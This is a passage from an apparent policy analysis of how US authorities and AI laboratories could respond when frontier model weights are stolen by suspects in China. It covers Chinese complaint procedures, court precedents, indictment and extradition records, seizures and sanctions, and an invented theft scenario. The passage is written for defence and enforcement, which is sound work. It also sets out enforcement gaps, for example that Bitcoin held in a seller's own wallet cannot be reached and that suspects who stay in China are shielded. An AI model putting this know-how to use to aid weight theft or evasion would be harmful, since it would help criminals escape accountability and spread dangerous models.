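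American prosecutors effectively cannot reach a Chinese citizen in China, however strong the evidence. On paper, the Chinese police could deport a Chinese-born suspect who has become an American citizen, but they might dispute his nationality. The MPS insisted that Chen Zhi was Chinese after he had taken Cambodian citizenship, and it could do the same with a naturalised American engineer. The FBI should therefore send proof of a suspect's American citizenship with its first request, before the ministry has taken a public position on his nationality. If China still claims him, he can be tried only in a Chinese court unless he travels abroad.

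## Asking China to prosecute the case itself

When only a Chinese court can try the thief, the laboratory that lost the weights can ask Chinese police to open a case, and the FBI can support it. Chinese courts imprison people for stealing technology, but almost all known victims have been Chinese companies. A trial would also leave the evidence and any recovered weights with the Chinese state.

### Filing the complaint

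The laboratory would be a better complainant than the FBI because Chinese law gives victims rights that a foreign police force doesn't have. A victim can file a complaint, challenge a refusal to open a case, hire a Chinese lawyer and claim compensation. The FBI can pass leads to the MPS and ask it to alert the local police who will receive the complaint.

Chinese police can take a computer crime case if the suspect lives in their area or the servers involved are there. If a hacker living in Chengdu stored the stolen weights in Hangzhou, the laboratory could file in either city. Hangzhou's police may know more about AI, but Chengdu would be the safer choice if the buyer were a large Hangzhou company. China can also prosecute its citizens for crimes they commit abroad, so it could try a Chinese hacker who worked from Bangkok.

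Chinese courts generally expect a foreign company's evidence to be notarized, and the laboratory must have it translated. Since November 2023 China has accepted the apostille, a standard international certificate, so the laboratory doesn't have to go to the Chinese consulate. Police rules on economic crime allow seven days to decide whether to open a case, or up to 60 if it is very complex. The FBI therefore can't wait for the complaint before it asks for a server to be preserved.

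Chinese prosecutors supervise the police and can order them to open a case they have refused. The Supreme People's Procuratorate's *White Paper on Intellectual Property Prosecution Work (2025)* (2026), published by China's national prosecution office, reports that prosecutors got police to open 272 intellectual-property cases in 2025 and to drop 538. They also joined 1,556 investigations early to advise on evidence. The dropped cases should concern a foreign complainant, because the office is campaigning against police who use criminal powers to interfere in business disputes, and a Chinese AI company accused of buying stolen weights would probably say the police were doing that in its case.

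### Proving secrecy and loss

A case from Jiangsu province shows what investigators have to prove. China IP Law Update's *China's SPP Releases 2025 Typical Cases of Criminal Intellectual Property Protection* (2026) translates the prosecutors' account. In June 2023, a carbon nanotube maker complained to local prosecutors that its secrets had appeared in a patent application. Three former employees had taken its catalyst formulas to a company they controlled in Inner Mongolia. The prosecutors told the victim what evidence to prepare, and police opened a case on June 20.

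The prosecutors suggested that police check published papers and patents to see whether the formulas had been secret, and have experts compare the two companies' technology. They also asked for research records and costs so that valuers could price the secrets. When the case reached them that December, they visited the victim, consulted industry experts and checked the valuers' method. They filed charges in October 2024, and the court convicted the three men in October 2025, 28 months after police opened the case.

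Proving that closed weights were secret should be easier, because nobody can work out billions of weights from published papers. Putting a value on the loss could still be difficult if police caught the thief before he sold anything. A prosecutor described a similar case in the *Procuratorial Daily* (2026), the prosecution service's newspaper. The thieves had not yet made a product, so investigators used a reasonable licence fee to estimate the loss at more than 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). The case lasted from September 2022 to February 2025.

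Chinese police know that their intellectual-property cases are slow. Xinhua's *Criminal Cases Fell in the First Five Months* (2026) describes such cases as hard to prove and lengthy, and says that police in Nanjing have cut the time these cases take by 40%. With a cut of that size, the nanotube case would still have taken well over a year.

A court can close the hearing to protect a trade secret if a party, such as the victim, asks, but it must still announce its verdict publicly. A closed hearing keeps out journalists and competitors, but the defence lawyers can still read the case file, so the laboratory should ask the police to keep technical details in the file to a minimum.

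### Chinese cases over chips, algorithms and models

No Chinese court appears to have publicly convicted anyone of stealing an AI model's weights. The closest criminal cases concern chips and other industrial secrets, while the known AI cases have ended in fines or civil judgments.

| Case | Conduct | Value or gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai chip designs | Zhang and 13 others took and used more than 40 items of a company's chip technology | 317 million yuan | Prison for all 14, with six years for Zhang |
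| Jiangsu nanotubes | Three former employees took catalyst formulas to another company | 37.4 million yuan | Three years and nine months for two men, three and a half years for the third |
| Shanghai chip purchasing | A manager, Tian, described his employer's wafer suppliers to a foreign consultancy for a fee | 3,600 yuan | Prison and a fine |
| Hangzhou AI prompts | An algorithm expert, Sun, passed materials for an AI model to his own firm | No published figure | A fine of 350,000 yuan, with no prison sentence |

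The Shanghai chip case suggests how seriously a Chinese court might treat a major theft of AI technology. The white paper doesn't name the victim, but press reports identified it as HiSilicon, Huawei's chip company.

The Hangzhou case involved AI more directly but led to a much milder penalty. Sun had worked for an AI company since 2011 and led the development of a model that reviewed documents or other material in a specialised field. In December 2023 he set up a firm in his spouse's name, and six months later he sent its researchers his employer's prompt templates, review rules and data-labelling instructions. The firm used them to build a similar model. According to the National Law Review's *China's SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* (2026), market regulators fined him in May 2026 and are handling the firm's conduct separately. The regulators can order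 a thief to stop and confiscate his gains, but they can't award damages to the victim or send anyone to prison.

Two civil cases deal more directly with algorithms and models. In the first, a technology company sued a rival, whose development team overlapped with its own, for using its recommendation algorithm to raise money and launch a competing app. The rival argued that the algorithm could not be secret because it used a published model. According to Wu and Zheng (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, the Shenzhen court rejected this defence. The ruling would help a laboratory whose secret weights use a well-known model design.

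The second is about a model's parameters, or weights. Douyin, TikTok's sister app in China, had trained a model that turned photographs into comic-style pictures. It sued Yiruike, the company behind the B612 camera app, for building the model's architecture and parameters into its own product. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected the model under the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not under copyright law. That September, China's highest court put a case on AI model weights, apparently this one, on a list of typical cases it publishes to guide lower courts, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025).

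The Douyin ruling helps a prosecutor show that weights have commercial value, but unfair competition under the general clause is not a crime. The court also rejected copyright protection, so prosecutors would have to charge weight theft under the trade-secret and hacking offences. This matters because Chinese prosecutors bring about twelve times as many cases for copyright infringement as for trade-secret theft. Liao Huijiao (2026), a doctoral researcher at Tongji University, argues that the law should protect model parameters as a separate kind of property. If courts agreed, prosecutors might be able to charge a weight thief with ordinary theft, but so far this is only an academic proposal.

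### When state security takes the case

The Tian case moved much faster than the nanotube case. Investigators from the Shanghai State Security Bureau, the local arm of the MSS, opened it on June 1, 2024, and the court sentenced Tian less than nine months later, after a closed hearing. The charge was illegally supplying trade secrets to a foreign organisation.

If a Chinese hacker sold an American laboratory's weights abroad, the laboratory would do better to base its complaint on the hacking and ordinary trade-secret offences, which the police investigate, than to propose the same charge. That charge carries heavier sentences, but it could also bring in the MSS, which has its own interest in American models and whose contract hackers might be among the suspects.

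*China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering a national security law against the theft of its AI models and that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access. Such a law would presumably protect Chinese developers first, but it could also affect foreign victims by making weight theft a matter for the Ministry of State Security (MSS) even when the police could have handled it.

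### What the police count as AI crime

China also has a campaign against AI-enabled crime, but its published figures mostly count rumours. At a press conference in July 2026, the MPS said criminals were using AI to fake identities and break into government and company systems, impersonate acquaintances or officials in frauds, and spread rumours. It gave a case total only for rumours, with more than 170 cases and 190 people in the first half of the year, according to CCTV News (2026). The ministry later published ten typical AI cases from 2026. ET Net (2026), a Hong Kong news service, reported that all ten were rumours, including one that a glass bridge in Zhangjiajie had collapsed, and that most of the people responsible received administrative penalties. The ministry also claimed to have solved more than 11,000 cases of "AI-generated and other" rumours by September, most of which evidently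 had little to do with AI.

*Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese police solved 258,000 telecom and online fraud cases in 2025. That figure covers every method, and there appears to be no separate official total for deepfake fraud. Individual cases show that police do pursue crimes involving AI. In 2023 a fraudster used a face-swapping program to pose as a businessman's friend on a video call and obtained 4.3 million yuan, most of which police intercepted. Later that year police in Hangzhou arrested four people who had attacked a company with ransomware and admitted using ChatGPT to improve it.

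Chinese authorities have treated the resale of foreign models mainly as a regulatory problem. They have penalised websites for offering ChatGPT to the public without approval, but did not treat OpenAI as the victim. An American laboratory could use the same approach. Public AI services in China generally have to register with the government, and the MPS said it inspected AI services more than 600 times in the first half of 2026 and took action over 30 times, including closing some of them. If someone in China openly ran a chatbot on stolen weights, regulators could shut it down as unregistered without first proving the theft. They would find it much harder to act against a private sale on a closed forum.

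### Would an American laboratory be treated like a Chinese one?

Chinese officials say they treat foreign and Chinese companies equally, and some cases support this. Fujian's market regulator reports in its *Typical Cases of Intellectual Property Protection in 2025* that officials in Quanzhou ruled for the American shoe company Skechers in 16 patent disputes within about three months. Prosecutors in Zhejiang handled more than 140 criminal cases over the intellectual property of foreign-invested enterprises, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Procuratorate Releases 2025 White Paper on Intellectual Property* (2026). In 2020 a Shanghai court sentenced the head of Lepin, which sold copies of Lego sets, to six years in prison.

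These victims do business in China, unlike American AI laboratories. Skechers sells shoes there and has a local company to file its claims, and a foreign-invested enterprise is a business in China with foreign owners. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. They have no local staff to complain to police, few Chinese customers to lose and no tax payments that would make a city government care about them. The cases also mostly concern trademarks, patents or copyright, where an inspector can compare two products directly.

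Statistics on who wins in Chinese courts don't settle the question. Renjun Bian studied Chinese patent judgments from 2014 and found that foreign patent owners did at least as well as Chinese ones. But those were civil cases that companies had chosen to file, often after judging that they had a good chance of winning. *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)* (Zhao 2026) analyses trade-secret judgments from the tribunal that hears technical appeals, but only those that are publicly available, and China has put fewer judgments online in recent years. A win rate would show little about criminal trials, because Chinese courts convict almost every defendant.

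A foreign victim's case is more likely to fail before trial than at trial. In 2025 prosecutors received 271 trade-secret suspects from the police and charged 159, or about 59%, compared with 76% for all intellectual-property crime. The comparison is rough because some suspects received in one year are charged in the next, but it suggests that trade-secret cases are harder to prove. They are also rare, making up fewer than one in 8,000 of the 1.4 million people whom Chinese prosecutors charged with crimes of all kinds in 2025, according to the national prosecution office's annual work report. None of these figures separates foreign victims from Chinese ones.

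Whether China prosecutes may depend more on who the accused is than on the victim's nationality. In 2011 the American company AMSC discovered that Sinovel, a partly state-owned Chinese maker of wind turbines, was using a stolen copy of AMSC's control software. An AMSC engineer in Austria had sold Sinovel the code. An Austrian court sent the engineer to prison, and AMSC complained to the Chinese authorities, but China does not appear to have charged anyone at Sinovel. An American jury convicted the company in 2018.

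China similarly does not appear to have investigated anyone on its territory over the Google files in the Linwei Ding case, although Ding had founded his company there. *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Ding, in his application to a Shanghai talent programme, proposed to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". Local officials are more likely to recruit someone who offers such help than to prosecute him.

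The dispute over distillation makes a complaint against a Chinese AI company even harder. In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of extracting the abilities of American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". China's commerce ministry called distillation a common practice and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). If the FBI supported a complaint that one of the four had bought stolen weights, an MPS officer could easily see it as part of the same campaign. A complaint against an independent hacker, supported by server logs, would avoid most of this suspicion.

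### What a conviction would achieve

A Chinese court might punish a weight thief more heavily than an American court would. The ringleader in the Shanghai chip case got six years and the nanotube thieves more than three, while Ding got a day less than 12 months. The cases are very different, but the Chinese courts accepted large valuations of the stolen technology, and Ding's judge apparently did not. The laboratory could also claim compensation during the criminal case. The white paper describes a victim in Shandong that recovered more than 8 million yuan over a stolen herbicide process, although a lone hacker could rarely pay that much.

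A Chinese conviction wouldn't prevent a second trial in the United States, because the American rule against double jeopardy doesn't cover foreign verdicts. If the thief travelled abroad after his release, the FBI could still try to have him arrested. By then, however, China could refuse to supply evidence under the 2000 Agreement.

The public would probably learn little from the trial. Suspects pleaded guilty under a leniency scheme in about 85% of the intellectual-property cases that prosecutors concluded in 2025, and a guilty plea usually shortens the hearing. Official summaries also give only surnames. But a victim is entitled to a copy of the judgment, which would normally give the defendants' full names, the charges and the main evidence. This is a good reason for the laboratory to file a complaint itself. The American victims apparently got none of this information after the arrests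 of 2015.

### Who would hold the recovered weights

If police seized a server with the weights on it, the file would become evidence. China's 2016 rules on electronic evidence require police to seal the original drive and send it to prosecutors with a backup copy, and both then go to the court. Experts who compare the file with the laboratory's original may also need a copy. An ordinary prosecution could therefore leave several state offices and an outside institute with a working frontier model.

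Sealing protects the drive against tampering, but it wouldn't stop another part of the state from asking for a copy. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets intelligence agencies call on other state bodies for help. In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to punish officials and experts who disclose trade secrets without authority, but the promise covers information submitted in a proceeding, so a file that police find on a suspect's server may fall outside it. Even if the file is covered, the laboratory couldn't enforce the promise itself and would probably never learn of a breach.

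After the trial, the court decides what happens to seized items. Chinese law requires the return of a victim's lawful property and the confiscation of things used in a crime. Returning the stolen file would not help the laboratory, which still has the original. The laboratory should ask the court to order every stolen copy destroyed and to record who held one, though it would have to trust the officials who carried out the order.

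To reduce the number of copies, the laboratory's lawyer could ask the police before the seizure to send prosecutors and experts only sampled blocks of the file, with hashes of the rest. The lawyer could also ask them to encrypt the original drive with a key that only the court holds. Chinese rules don't seem to forbid this, but they don't require the police to agree, and some prosecutors would worry that a defence lawyer might challenge an incomplete file.

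The timing is also bad for the victim. The state would have the weights from the day police seized them, when the model is most valuable, but the thief might not be sentenced for another two years, by which time the laboratory will probably have released a better model. For a model like Mythos, this is a strong reason to have the hosting company erase the file before police arrive. For a model close to what Chinese developers already publish, the state would gain much less from a copy, and a Chinese prosecution would be worth the risk.

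## When China will not help: indictments, third-country arrests and seizures

If Chinese police don't answer and Chinese prosecutors won't take the case, the United States can still charge the suspect. An American court can't start a trial without him, so he can avoid one by staying in China. Prosecutors file charges anyway because he may one day travel abroad, and because the charges help the government go after his money, websites and customers.

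### What an indictment does

An indictment is a charge that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecutors' side. The jurors need probable cause, a much lower standard than a trial jury applies. Prosecutors usually have five years from the crime to get an indictment for hacking, wire fraud or trade-secret theft, and the case can then stay open for the rest of the suspect's life. Ahmad Umar Agha, who hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, was sentenced to 42 months in prison after more than a decade on the run (Kovacs, 2026, *Syrian Hacker Gets Prison Time in US*).

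A judge can seal an indictment to keep it secret until police have the suspect. Unaware of the charges, he may fly to a country that extradites people to the United States, where police can arrest him when he lands. A public indictment gives him a reason to stay at home. But once the indictment is public, the Treasury can announce sanctions based on the same facts, allies can cite the evidence, and anyone who later buys the stolen file will find it hard to claim that he thought it was legitimate.

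### The record since 2014

The table lists the Justice Department's main announcements of hacking charges against Chinese nationals from May 2014 to July 2025. Security firms give hacking groups names like APT10.

| Announced | Accused | Alleged targets | Charged | Brought before a US court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | Army officers | Westinghouse, US Steel and four others | 5 | 0 |
| July 2014 | Su Bin, a businessman | Boeing and other aircraft makers | 1 | 1 |
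| August 2017 | Yu Pingan, a malware supplier | American companies | 1 | 1 |
| November 2017 | Staff of Boyusec, a security firm | Moody's, Siemens, Trimble | 3 | 0 |
| October 2018 | MSS officers, hackers and two insiders | Makers of aircraft engines and parts | 10 | 0 |
| December 2018 | APT10 | IT service companies and their clients | 2 | 0 |
| May 2019 | Wang Fujie | The health insurer Anthem | 1 | 0 |
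| February 2020 | Army officers | The credit bureau Equifax | 4 | 0 |
| July 2020 | Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi | Hundreds of organisations | 2 | 0 |
| September 2020 | APT41 | More than 100 companies | 5 | 0 |
| July 2021 | APT40 | Companies, universities, governments | 4 | 0 |
| March 2024 | APT31 | Politicians, companies, critics of Beijing | 7 | 0 |
| December 2024 | Guan Tianfeng | Users of Sophos firewalls | 1 | 0 |
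| March 2025 | i-Soon staff, MPS officers, two other hackers | Government agencies, dissidents, companies | 12 | 0 |
| July 2025 | Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu | Universities, users of Microsoft Exchange | 2 | 1 |

That makes 60 people charged, of whom three came before an American court. Su and Yu pleaded guilty, and Xu Zewei is awaiting trial. The count includes only named Chinese nationals. It leaves out sealed cases, people charged only with laundering money or harassing dissidents, and two Malaysian businessmen whom Malaysia arrested over their alleged work with APT41. It also leaves out Yanjun Xu, an MSS officer whose case was about recruiting an insider. Including him brings the totals to 61 charged, four in court and three convicted.

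In all four cases that reached court, American authorities kept the charges secret until the arrest. Police do not appear to have caught anyone on the list whose charges the United States made public first. Agha's case shows that a public charge can eventually lead to prison, but he was Syrian, and China has been much better able than Syria to shelter suspects.

### Suspects who travelled

Yanjun Xu worked for the MSS in Jiangsu province and collected aviation technology. Using a false name and claiming to represent a science association, he arranged in 2017 for an engineer at GE Aviation, based near Cincinnati, to give a talk in Nanjing. GE and the FBI found out, and the engineer agreed to help. With FBI guidance, he kept writing to Xu and sent him a list of the files on his work laptop. Xu wanted to copy the laptop and agreed to meet him in Belgium, where police arrested Xu on April 1,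 2018.

Belgium extradited him that October, the first extradition of an MSS officer to the United States. A Cincinnati jury convicted him in November 2021 of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets, and a year later a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison. The United States released him in the exchange of November 2024, about six and a half years after his arrest. An MSS officer who wanted model weights could approach an AI engineer in the same way, and the FBI would depend on the engineer or his employer to report it.

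A Texas grand jury indicted Xu Zewei, an alleged contract hacker, in November 2023, and the indictment stayed sealed for 20 months. Italian police arrested him at Milan's Malpensa airport on July 3, 2025, when he arrived from China for a holiday. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that he worked for Shanghai Powerock and took orders from the MSS's Shanghai bureau. In February 2020 he allegedly broke into a Texas university's network, and an MSS officer then told him which Covid-19 researchers' mailboxes to copy. Prosecutors also link him to Hafnium, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software and, according to the FBI, compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

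Punto Informatico's *Estradato negli USA hacker del gruppo Silk Typhoon* reports that the Milan appeal court and Italy's justice minister approved the extradition. Italy handed him over on April 25, 2026, and he pleaded not guilty in Houston. Punto Informatico puts his maximum sentence at more than 100 years, but the terms the Justice Department lists for the nine counts add up to 97, and American judges rarely impose sentences close to such totals. His case does not appear to have gone to trial by early December. Zhang, his co-defendant, is still at large.

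Although prosecutors described Xu as working for an intelligence service, they charged him with hacking, wire fraud and identity theft. Extradition treaties usually exclude political offences, so these charges probably made it easier for Italy to extradite him. Prosecutors could bring similar charges against a contractor who stole weights. The Justice Department also says that China's contract hackers sell other buyers information the government doesn't want, so weights stolen for espionage could end up in an ordinary criminal sale.

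Ordinary criminals are easier to bring to court. Zheng Zhao appeared in a California court on October 23, 2026, after the Netherlands extradited him, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of laundering money for scam centres in Cambodia. Their investigation found 174 American victims and traced more than $36.9 million of victims' money to a single account in the Bahamas. Zhao and others allegedly had the bank convert the money into Tether, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar, and send it to a digital wallet in Cambodia.

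Cybernews' *Chinese national extradited over alleged $36.9M crypto scam* reports that prosecutors charged Zhao in August 2025 and that eight others have pleaded guilty. Zhao has not been convicted and faces up to 20 years in prison. The Chinese outlet Ziniu News reported the extradition in neutral terms in *涉“杀猪盘”洗钱3690万美元，中国男子从荷兰被引渡至美国* (2026). Beijing does not appear to have protested, though it did in the case of Xu Zewei, when foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the United States of inventing the charges and urged Italy not to become its accomplice.

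A drug case from the same period also moved faster than the hacker Xu's. Two weeks after the arrest in Milan, Guatemalan police arrested Wenshen Xu, a Chinese national living in Honduras, at American request. Guatemala extradited him in about six and a half months, while Italy took almost ten to extradite the hacker. According to the DEA's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Narcotics Trafficking, Money Laundering, and Material Support* (2026), Wenshen Xu pleaded guilty in June 2026 to cocaine and money-laundering conspiracies and to supporting a terrorist organisation, a Mexican cartel.

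These are only a few cases, and the suspects' choice of country mattered as much as their crimes. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Guatemala all have extradition treaties with the United States, and none depends on Beijing as Cambodia does. Cambodia sent Chen Zhi to China, which "effectively shields Chen from US jurisdiction", the crime researcher Jacob Sims said in *Alleged cybercrime kingpin arrested and extradited to China, Cambodia says* (Regan, 2026). The FBI could reach a weight thief who spent his money in Rome, but in Phnom Penh it might have to compete with the MPS for him.

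The FBI can sometimes catch a suspect through an undercover operation instead of waiting for him to travel on holiday. Xu Jiaqiang, a software developer, kept a copy of his American employer's secret source code when he left the company, which press reports identified as IBM. He sent some of the code to undercover officers posing as customers, and agents arrested him in December 2015 after he met one of them near New York. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Economic Espionage* reports that he pleaded guilty to all six counts and admitted intending to benefit a Chinese health agency. He was sentenced to five years in prison.

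His case is the closest precedent for stolen weights, because he was also offering a secret file that he could copy endlessly. An undercover buyer could get a sample of the weights to compare with the laboratory's original, and might persuade the seller to travel abroad. Some countries regard luring a suspect across a border as a breach of their sovereignty, so the Justice Department requires prosecutors to get approval from its international office before they try it.

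### Do charges deter hackers?

The FBI argues that hackers will fear arrest abroad. Brett Leatherman, who runs its cyber division, said that their protection in China "does not extend the moment you cross a border", according to CNA's *Chinese hackers vulnerable to US arrest if they travel, FBI official says*. This threat should deter a contractor who wants to take his family to Italy more than it deters an army officer, who needs permission to leave China anyway. It should be most effective against a criminal who steals for money, because he has more to spend and no government to look after him.

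The evidence that charges reduce hacking is thin. FireEye recorded a fall in Chinese intrusions that began soon after the charges of May 2014, but Xi's military reforms and the 2015 accord may also have contributed. Later evidence counts against such an effect. Mandiant, a security firm that had been part of FireEye, found that APT41 broke into at least six American state governments' networks between May 2021 and February 2022, in a campaign that began eight months after prosecutors announced charges against five alleged members.

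Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams, writing for the legal site Lawfare in 2018, called the strategy of indicting Chinese hackers a failure. They argued that hacking had continued and that repeated charges without arrests could make the United States look weak. Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reviewed charges against state-linked hackers from several countries. They thought the charges should not be judged on deterrence alone, because charges also support sanctions and help set rules for how states behave. Third Way, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2018 that about three in 1,000 reported cybercrime incidents of all kinds led to an arrest.

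None of these studies isolates the effect of an indictment. Researchers can't observe intrusions that hackers were too frightened to attempt, and a group that seems to vanish may have changed its tools. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on Beijing, published *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), which calls the extradition from Italy rare and notes a marked increase in Chinese hacking. After twelve years, four of the 61 people charged have appeared in court, so the risk to any one hacker is small. The strongest reasons for charging people who will never stand trial therefore have little to do with deterrence.

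### What publicity gains and costs

An indictment puts names, dates and companies on the public record for others to use. After the charges against Xu Zewei and Zhang were published, the security firm SentinelOne looked up companies linked to the two men and found more than ten patents for tools that collect data from phones, computers and routers. Neither the FBI nor the hackers had publicized these products. In December 2018 Britain, Australia and other allies joined the United States in blaming China for APT10's intrusions, on the same day that prosecutors announced the charges. In March 2024 Britain imposed sanctions alongside the American charges against APT31. A government asked to arrest a weight thief or take down a server will find it easier to agree if it can read the accusation first.

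Public mistakes are also harder to take back. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced that a Chinese hacking group had claimed victims including the Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* that the revised version called them targets and said the hackers had breached only some of them. The FBI's affidavit said the attempts on NASA and the Senate had failed. Beijing routinely calls American charges fabricated, and errors like this help it make that case. In a suspected weight theft, prosecutors would have to take particular care not to announce that a whole model had been stolen when the logs showed only an attempt.

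Publicity can also expose sources. If prosecutors quote a hacker's private messages, he learns that someone was reading them, and his colleagues will switch to new accounts. Prosecutors can leave out the most sensitive material, and a judge can let them replace classified documents with summaries at trial. But the intelligence agency that found the thief may still prefer to keep watching him, especially if he could lead it to the buyer.

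China's clearest retaliation was against Canada, which arrested Su Bin in 2014 at American request. About five weeks later, China detained Kevin and Julia Garratt, a Canadian couple who ran a café near the North Korean border. Their lawyer said Chinese officials had made clear that they wanted Canada to block Su's extradition. Su agreed to go to the United States, where he was sentenced to 46 months in prison. Kevin Garratt did not get home until September 2016. China does not appear to have detained any Italians over Italy's arrest of Xu Zewei.

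China has also copied the American practice of publicly accusing foreign state hackers. In April 2025, police in Harbin announced that they were seeking three people they said worked for the US National Security Agency, over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. The Harbin police are part of the Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which the FBI would ask for help with a theft of model weights.

Americans in China also risk detention. The Standard's *China moves US scholar Min Zin to criminal detention facility* reports that China has held the seismologist Youlin Chen since November 2024 and Min Zin, a scholar of Myanmar origin, since June 2026. Neither government has publicly connected them to a hacking case, and China detained Chen before Xu's arrest. Still, if American police held a Chinese national over the theft of a well-known model, Beijing would have American prisoners to offer in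 exchange.

### Acting against the seller without an arrest

A seller of stolen model weights needs a place to advertise, a place to store the file and a way to collect payment. The United States can attack all three while the seller stays in Chengdu.

Domain seizures work best when the seller has a public website. A judge signs a warrant, and the registry that runs the domain redirects visitors to an FBI notice. An American company runs the registry for .com and .net, so the warrant binds it wherever the seller lives. On August 26, 2026, the FBI seized three domains that supported two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, and both platforms stopped working. QScan found and infected vulnerable devices, and QTRouter used them to disguise the origin of attacks (Avcioglu 2026, *Chinese-backed hackers targeted NASA, Fed, Justice Department, Senate*).

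A Nanjing company ran the platforms, and its clients included the MSS and the Chinese military, according to The Indian Express' *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*. Accounts of the operation mention no arrests or charges. But having customers made the company easier to trace, as it would a seller of stolen weights. Damon Rouse, a security engineer at the American firm Lumen, said in The Indian Express' *How China-linked hackers targeted NASA, Senate and US critical networks*, "If you're getting paying customers, you have a paper trail." A gang that made one private sale would leave a much shorter trail. Domain seizures also can't reach a forum on the Tor network, which has no domain registry.

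Investigators can seize cryptocurrency if it is held at an exchange that obeys a court order or if they obtain the wallet's key. Tether's issuer can also freeze Tether in anyone's wallet, and often does so when police ask. If the weights' buyer paid in Tether, as the gang in the Zhao case was paid out, the FBI should send that request on the day it identifies the wallet. Bitcoin in a seller's own wallet is out of reach without the key. Public charges can help with seizures. After the United States charged Chen Zhi, Singapore, Thailand, Hong Kong and Taiwan seized or froze assets linked to him, Regan reports.

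The Treasury can impose sanctions without going to court. In December 2024 it sanctioned Guan Tianfeng and his employer, Sichuan Silence, on the day prosecutors published the charges against him. Sanctions freeze the target's property in the United States and forbid Americans to do business with the target, so foreign banks and cloud companies usually drop the target too. Sanctions would hardly hurt a hacker who keeps his savings in yuan, but they could ruin an AI company that bought the weights and wanted foreign customers. The State Department used a law written for trade-secret theft against the firms connected to Linwei Ding, and that law would work well against such a buyer.

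The laboratory can ask hosts directly to remove the file, and most reputable ones will act on a credible notice. Meta did this when its LLaMA model leaked in 2023, but copies still spread through file-sharing networks, which have no central host. In April 2021 a US court let the FBI remove malicious code that the Hafnium hackers had left on hundreds of computers in the United States. A judge might follow that precedent and let agents delete stolen weights from hijacked American servers, but a Chinese court would treat doing so on a machine in Hangzhou as a crime.

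Companies can bring civil suits without relying on prosecutors. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people for using customers' stolen keys to run its AI services without the usual safeguards and selling others access. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, which helped its investigators. Two months later Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A laboratory could likewise sue the unknown sellers of its stolen weights and use court orders to get records from hosting companies in the United States.

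Damages are realistic only against a company with business to lose outside China. Motorola Solutions won more than $400 million from the Chinese radio maker Hytera over stolen source code. In 2024 an appeals court let Motorola recover profits from sales outside the United States because Hytera had also marketed the radios in the United States. Hytera also pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in January 2025. A Chinese cloud company with American customers might settle to avoid such a case. A company that sells only in China could ignore the judgment, because Chinese courts seldom enforce American ones.

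### Would a public charge close the channel?

China suspended the joint cyber working group over the 2014 charges, but later charges have not closed a channel. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged two MPS officers and i-Soon's staff, and eight months later the MPS received the FBI director in Beijing. In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei around the time the MPS was working with the FBI on the Dubai raid. Xi's visit to Washington went ahead a month after the August operation against QScan. China has got used to American charges, and by 2025 it had a trade truce to protect.

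So a charge against a private thief would probably do little harm to the FBI's other cases with the MPS. That harm would be more likely if the indictment accused serving officials, as in 2014, or if it appeared while the two presidents were quarrelling over something else. Naming a large Chinese AI company as the buyer might also provoke Beijing more than charging any number of hackers.

The FBI faces a harder choice before it charges anyone, because asking the MPS for help can spoil an arrest abroad. If agents give the ministry the suspect's name, an officer may warn him, or the ministry may stop him from leaving China. Xu Zewei boarded his flight to Milan because he didn't know he was wanted. Agents who have both a server address and a name could send Beijing only the address and keep the indictment sealed, but they would lose the chance that Chinese police would question the man at once.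 If Beijing doesn't answer for months and he doesn't travel, prosecutors lose little by publishing the charge.

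## A worked case: stolen weights offered for sale

The following case is invented, but the police records cited alongside it are real. A laboratory in San Francisco sells access to a closed frontier model. The weights are about one trillion numbers stored at one byte each, so the file is about 1 terabyte. A criminal gang gets in with a supplier's stolen password, copies the weights to a rented server in Hangzhou, and handles its messages and payments on a second server there. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, a security firm tells the laboratory that someone on a restricted forum is offering the model to a single buyer for $3 million in cryptocurrency.

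The laboratory's network records show the address of the Hangzhou server. Within days the FBI suspects two people, a Chinese hacker in Chengdu who rented the servers and an American in Shenzhen who wrote the advertisement. Nothing suggests that either works for a government.

### The clock

A terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a line that carries 100 megabits (100 million bits) a second needs 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours, to copy the file. A 1-gigabit line needs about 2.2 hours. If the file reached Hangzhou on Thursday evening, the gang could have made ten more copies at gigabit speed by the time the laboratory hears of the sale.

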